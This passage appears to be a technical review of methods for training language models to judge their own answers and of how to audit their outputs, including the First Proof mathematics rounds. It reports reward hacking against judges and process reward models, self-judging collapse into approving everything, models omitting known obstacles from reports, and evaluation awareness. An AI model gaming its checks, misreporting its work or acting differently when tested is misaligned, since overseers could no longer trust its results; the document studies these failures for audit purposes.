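Some other penalties for bad forecasts don't preserve this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, a right answer given with confidence q earns 1 + log q, and a wrong one earns log(1 − q). A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence then averages −0.07. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

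Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA. In one comparison, they added a separate classifier of the same size to predict whether the model's answers were right. The AUC measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error | Unfamiliar AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
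| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. Asking for this discussion lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the usual reward only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the discussion.

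Calibration on unfamiliar tasks improved but was still poor. An average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is too large for a user who needs to tell 75% confidence from 95%. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, as if it were 80% sure of 408 and 70% sure of 398.

Stated confidence is more flexible than trained abstention, because users can apply different thresholds to one model. Confidence scores can also be used to weight a majority vote, and Damani and colleagues found this more accurate than an ordinary vote. But on MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained directly to abstain scored higher whenever wrong answers were penalized. They compared their own method with their own version of the Brier-trained model, so this result needs independent confirmation.

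### Learning to solve and check together

A model that can judge a finished solution could catch mistakes that a general sense of difficulty would miss. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train this skill alongside problem-solving, using a method called RISE. At each training step, the model writes solutions and a program compares their final answers with an answer key. The model then receives some of these solutions in a new prompt and has to predict the score the program gave each one. A correct prediction earns a reward, and a single PPO update trains the model on both tasks.

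They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 mathematics problems and compared each with a control trained only to solve problems. The figures are averages over five benchmarks. The last column gives the approximate score of a checker that calls every solution wrong.

| Model size | Problems solved, control → RISE | Checking accuracy, control → RISE | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 75.6% |
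| 3 billion | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 57.1% |

Much of the large rise in checking accuracy that Liu and colleagues emphasise may reflect a change in the verdict the models usually give. Each control's checking accuracy is close to its share of right answers, as it would be if it approved nearly everything. The smallest RISE model did no better than a checker that rejects everything. The two larger RISE models beat such a checker by about 8 and 12 points, which is better evidence of real checking.

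The benefit for final answers was small. Weighting a vote among four samples by the model's own verdicts added 1.9 points for the largest model and 0.2 for the middle one. Words such as "verify" and "recheck" appeared in 6.5% of the largest model's solutions and 5.5% of the control's, so RISE rarely led the model to check its work openly while solving.

The model also had to practice checking on solutions from its current policy. When Liu and colleagues used solutions from a previously trained model instead, the model being trained solved problems about as well but became much worse at checking its own work.

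### Checking proofs without an answer key

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so a checker has to assess the argument itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model in three stages to write and judge proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

1. Experts gave sample proofs a score s of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for a prediction of s′.
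2. A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score for invented reasons. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and a *meta-verifier* learned to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
3. The proof generator learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, using the verifier's judgments as its reward.

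The third stage was necessary because the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward became

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the quality of the generator's analysis. If m is 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
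|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always earns more than hiding it, but correcting the fault earns more still. (An analysis that overlooks a fault would probably also have a lower m, which would widen the difference.)

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and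 they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For the problems it fully solved, its proofs had passed all 64 checks. For the others, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

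These expert grades are strong evidence that the complete system works. They don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because the system also used a very large search. The study's results on the olympiad's shortlisted problems are weaker evidence, because the system's own verifier graded the solutions and may miss the same errors as the generator.

### Drift towards approving everything

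RISE uses an answer key to score both solving and checking. In each round of DeepSeekMath-V2, the researchers train the verifier first and then start the generator from a copy of it, so updates to the generator do not appear to change the verifier that scores it. A single model that supplies its own rewards during training can come to approve everything.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this problem in instruction-following. They turned each instruction into a checklist with items such as whether a response has exactly three bullet points. A judge answers "Yes" or "No" for each item, and the reward depends on the share of items that pass. Checklists made judging more reliable, raising GPT-OSS-20B's Youden index from 0.14 when it judged whole responses to 0.59 when it judged separate items.

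When the model judged its own responses without safeguards, its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse* and give two reasons for it. A model tends to overrate the kinds of response it readily produces. Also, because the same parameters generate and judge the responses, an update can raise the measured reward by making "Yes" more likely instead of improving the responses.

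Soft-SVeRL adds several safeguards:

- The model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with gold labels, so its standard for "Yes" does not come only from its own output.
- It practises on its own recent responses, using its majority verdicts as labels when they are clear enough.
- A penalty lowers the probability of "Yes" on items that received at least one "Yes" in responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

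Together, these prevented the collapse for 100 steps but raised the IFEval score only modestly, to 77.0%. Training with GPT-OSS-20B as an outside judge reached 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. Using the starting model as the judge, without training it further, left the score at 73.8%. Self-judging therefore has two separate problems, drift and a weak judge, and stopping the drift does not fix the weak judge.

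### Outside evidence and the choice of method

Each method reduces or redirects the need for outside evidence, but none removes it.

| Method | Outside evidence during training | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for wrong answers | A verdict on each answer | The cost of an error is known before training |
| Brier reward | A verdict on each answer | Users need different thresholds or want to weight votes |
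| RISE | An answer key for both solving and checking | The developer will choose among several samples |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores for proofs and for analyses of them | There is no final answer, but experts can grade examples |
| Soft-SVeRL | Gold labels for some judgments, and checklists from another model | No better judge is available or affordable |

For tasks with an answer key, a penalty of λ = 1 is a sensible first choice because it is simple and, in both studies, prevented many errors while losing few right answers. A developer with access to a stronger judge should use it instead of self-judging. Anyone who trains a model to check itself should report its false-positive and false-negative rates separately, since the RISE results show how misleading checking accuracy can be.

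Errors in the verifier also distort what the model learns about its own uncertainty. If the errors are random, the verifier accepts an answer with probability ρ⁺ + Jp, where p is the chance that the answer is right, and the rewards train the model to estimate this number instead of p. With the model verifier from MATH-500, where ρ⁺ is 0.336 and J is 0.502, the Brier reward is highest when the model states 46% confidence in an answer that is right only 25% of the time. With λ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the model has a 33% chance of being right. A trainer who knows the error rates can restore the 50% threshold by raising the penalty λ to 1.42. But if a misprinted answer key gives 17 × 24 as 398, training would make the model confident in that answer, and no penalty can correct this.

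## Testing outputs where no verifier reached

A developer may claim that a trained model gives true answers even to problems that no verifier scored. High accuracy on a familiar benchmark can't establish this, because memorised answers and exploited checkers raise it too. Someone who has to judge the claim can work through six steps:

1. Score outputs with an independent standard at the start and end of training, and compare the results with the training reward.
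2. Use problems newer than the model, several model families, and a baseline trained with random rewards.
3. Change the facts of a problem and see whether the answer follows.
4. Grade the reasoning as well as the answer.
5. Measure calibration and abstention.
6. Break the results down by problem.

### Scoring with an independent standard

The independent standard can reveal exploitation only if it differs in kind from the verifier, because otherwise the same outputs may fool both. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy against reasoning models acting as judges. The policy's outputs also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers trusted, and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

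Trusted labels need checking as well. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments about steps in mathematical solutions.

Record-keeping can also introduce errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes proofs and three others judge them. In one case, the prover's output included an incorrect solution and a false claim that a known mathematical bound was too loose. Two judges evaluated the proof and rejected it. The third crashed, but the program stored the crash as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. If the proof had been correct, the crash would have counted as a false negative, so an auditor should record technical failures separately.

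Suppose experts examine 300 randomly chosen outputs that the verifier accepted, and find errors in 24. The estimated error rate is 24/300 = 8%. For a proportion p among n independent cases, Wilson's formula gives the 95% confidence interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval here runs from 5.4% to 11.6%, so the sample is compatible with a developer's claim of a 6% error rate, but not with a claim of 3%.

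The interval would be too narrow if the 300 outputs were five answers to each of 60 problems, because errors on the same problem tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on different answers to one problem. With that correlation, the sample would be only as informative as 300/(1 + 4 × 0.53) ≈ 96 independent outputs, and the interval would widen to between 4% and 15%. Checking one answer to each of 300 problems is a better use of the experts' time.

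The 8% is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. To find the false-positive rate, the experts must also examine rejected outputs. Suppose the verifier accepted 6,000 outputs out of 10,000, and experts find 45 correct answers among 300 of the rejected ones. Scaling up both samples gives:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,520 | 480 | 6,000 |
| Rejected | 600 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
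| Total | 6,120 | 3,880 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is 480/3,880 = 12.4%, the false-negative rate is 600/6,120 = 9.8%, and J is 0.78.

Samples of this size can reveal only fairly large changes in the error rate. If experts had found 12 errors in 300 accepted outputs at the start of training, the rise from 4% to 8% would have an interval of about 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. That is weak evidence that the policy has begun to exploit the verifier, so it would be worth having experts check a larger sample.

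### New problems and baselines

Testing on problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff rules out memorised answers. The test also needs a random-reward baseline and a second model family, because random rewards gave one Qwen model most of the improvement on MATH-500 that correct rewards did, but helped Llama models little or not at all.

A second useful baseline rewards only the format of the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learn to put their answers in the box that a checker reads, and that changing only how answers are extracted can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. The auditor should therefore extract answers the same way before and after training, using a method that also recognises answers outside the box.

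Published successes don't show how many attempts failed, so *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians.

### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten such problems in February 2026, from fields including symplectic geometry, stochastic analysis and numerical linear algebra. Each problem had come up in the research of one of the eleven organisers and had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The organisers posted encrypted proofs, gave the public about a week to try the problems, and released the solutions on 13 February.

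The organisers had already tried many of the problems on GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, allowing one attempt and no follow-up. Their paper says only that the best public systems struggled with many of them. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. A reader therefore could not tell from the confident tone which proofs were correct.

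*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's separate attempt on all ten problems with an internal model that was still in training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the work a one-week side project and admitted that its methodology left a lot to be desired. Using feedback from experts, OpenAI gave two counts of the proofs it thought had a high chance of being correct: six (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and five (the same list without problem 2). The Sociable presents six as the revised figure, but OpenAI more probably revised six down to five, since mathematicians had found possible gaps in at least one of the six and OpenAI's page dates from 20 February, six days after it released the proofs.

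These counts also don't measure what the model could do alone, because human experts worked with it. First Proof's rules forbid human mathematical input, but Scientific American reports that several other submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations with a model.

The February problems never received final verdicts. The Harvard Mathematics Department explains that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself. In later rounds, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited experts to grade the results.

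*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in June 2026, which tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and organise its work. Thirty experts graded 39 anonymised solutions, with two or three experts for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without another review. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, but no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Nature calls this the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

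First Proof (2026) published the results of its third round on 14 October. A harness called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. In June, ProofCouncil had solved seven and OpenAI's model had solved five. Between them, the systems in the third round solved all ten problems, but a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

These are good results on problems that no training verifier had scored, and they show that a system trained partly by selection can produce true outputs well beyond the problems whose answers it was trained against. But they are imprecise, because seven successes in ten are compatible with an underlying success rate from 40% to 89%, and the problems changed between rounds. ProofCouncil also used GPT-6 Astra as a base model and cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Its nine proofs are therefore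 the result of a model combined with search and checking, and Astra's seven are closer to what a user would get from one query.

### Changing the facts of a problem

Nozick's conditions for truth-tracking suggest two tests. The answer should change when a relevant fact changes (sensitivity) and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes (adherence). An auditor can also add versions of the question that have no answer or that assert something false.

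| Change to 17 × 24 | New prompt | Response that tracks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | What is 17 × 25? | 425 |
| Wording only | What do twenty-four seventeens make? | 408 |
| Missing fact | What is 17 times my secret number? | The question can't be answered |
| False claim | Prove that 17 × 24 = 398 | The claim is false |

Results are most informative when each original problem is paired with its altered version. Suppose a model solves both versions of 120 problems, only the original version of 50, only the altered version of 10, and neither version of 20. Its accuracy falls from 85% on the originals to 65% on the altered versions. If the alteration made no difference, the 60 problems with one success would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. But the altered versions may be harder, so the auditor also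 needs results from people, or from a model that has never seen the originals.

One problem in First Proof's second round was an alteration of this kind. Richard Schwartz had published a proof in 2025 that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For the test, he replaced the paper, which bends without stretching, with a surface made of triangles whose edges shrink or stretch in a prescribed way, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

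Three systems adapted the published argument to the new surface, and their solutions passed with minor revisions. Momus, a harness from Princeton, applied the published theorem directly, although it covers only surfaces that keep their lengths. The referees rejected its solution, which Momus had described as partial. Because the limit is √3 in both versions, checking only the number would have missed this error.

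The successful solutions followed the changed facts, but they don't show that the systems could have found the central idea themselves. Two of them reproduced Schwartz's argument down to the labels in his figures without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. To test for more than skilful adaptation, an auditor should therefore include problems that don't closely resemble any in the literature.

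The wording of a question also matters, because "prove that" gives away the right answer and "prove or disprove" does not. In the same round, a problem in computability theory asked whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't. A prompt asking for a proof of existence would have hidden this error.

### Grading the reasoning

An answer can be right even if the argument for it fails. Another problem in the second round asked for which values of p a weighted sum of random events, each with probability p, reaches its average with probability at least p. The mathematicians who set it suspect that every p up to 1/3 qualifies, but think a full proof would be very hard. A harness from UCLA correctly showed that no larger p qualifies except 1/2 and 1. However, its argument that the remaining values qualify depended on a lemma that the referees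 disproved with a counterexample, and that did not seem to appear in the work the solution cited for it.

The referees often saw solutions that explained routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. An auditor with little time should therefore begin with the hardest step and the citations. Polished writing is not a useful guide to whether a proof is correct. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that poor writing used to reveal poor mathematicians, whereas AI proofs, right or wrong, "will always look convincing".

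Language models can help choose which proofs experts should read first. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of faults in proofs from withdrawn conference submissions. Reviewers had found a flaw in some of these proofs and had described others as correct. A flawed proof received a worse rating than a correct one with probability 0.81. The model would therefore misrank roughly one such pair in five, so its ratings are accurate enough for sorting proofs but not for certifying them.

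A weaker check compares only the final statements. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) applied this check to its own system on the problems from First Proof's third round, with a second language model as the grader. The paper states that these grades are not proof reviews, so they can't be compared directly with the referees' scores.

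A reasoning judge is less useful for an audit if it was also the training reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a *process reward model*, which scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its improvement in reward disappeared. Rephrasing should not affect whether an argument is valid, so a large part of the improvement came from style. In another study, using a process reward model to reward solutions lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%.

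Even after a proof kernel accepts a formal proof, the auditor has to check that it matches the proof readers receive. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper's proof and the Lean proof do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean's acceptance supports the theorem but not the paper's argument for it.

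### Measuring calibration and abstention

To measure calibration, the auditor records the model's confidence in each answer before anyone grades it, then compares confidence with accuracy. To assess abstention, the auditor needs both the share of questions the model answers and its accuracy on those. The February proofs show why this matters. The models confidently attempted every problem and were right on about a fifth of them.

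In its third round, First Proof introduced negative scores so that withholding a wrong proof would score better than submitting it. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or above. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their base models. The last column below is a simplified score that adds one point for each correct solution and subtracts one for each solution that scored below 0.5.

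| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct | Correct share | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 9 | 90% | +8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | +4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 60% | +1 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 4 | 40% | −2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 0% | −10 |

Siege, from Anthropic, declined half of the problems. This put it ahead of MerLean on the simplified score, although MerLean solved one more problem. But two of Siege's five submissions failed, and five is too few to show whether it could distinguish its correct proofs from its incorrect ones. To find out, an auditor would have to obtain and grade the proofs that Siege withheld. If those were correct as often as the ones it submitted, abstaining reduced the number of answers without making them more accurate.

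A model should also report honestly on how it did its work. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that the two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This is the developer's own finding, and the statement, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doesn't include a rate. If a program fails two of its ten tests and the model reports only that eight passed, the report is true, but a reader will probably assume that the program works. An auditor can detect such omissions only by comparing the report with a log of what the model did.

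OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of recognising a test, called *evaluation awareness*, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises an audit may be more careful during it than in ordinary use. The auditor should therefore include questions from ordinary use and present them in the same form, with no sign that they belong to a test.

### Breaking results down by problem

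Averages can hide losses on individual problems, as they did for models trained on majority votes. They can also make a narrow improvement look general. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of audio tasks in which about two-thirds of the improvement came from a single template of speech sounds.

A verifier's errors may be just as uneven. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained with this verifier would get far less reward for solving hard problems than for solving easy ones, which a single false-negative rate would not show.

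The auditor needs many attempts at each problem to tell whether training changed the model's success rate on it. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem both before and after training, one attempt before and one after will show a false loss in 25% of cases and a false gain in another 25%. With 64 attempts before and 64 after, the two measured success rates will usually be within about 17 percentage points of each other, so a larger difference is probably real. An auditor who makes hundreds of these comparisons should still expect some large differences by chance, and should confirm apparent losses with new attempts.

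The breakdown should also include subjects that the training did not cover, because testing only the trained subject can miss a drop in accuracy elsewhere. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with a checker that wrongly rejected certain formats, the model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.
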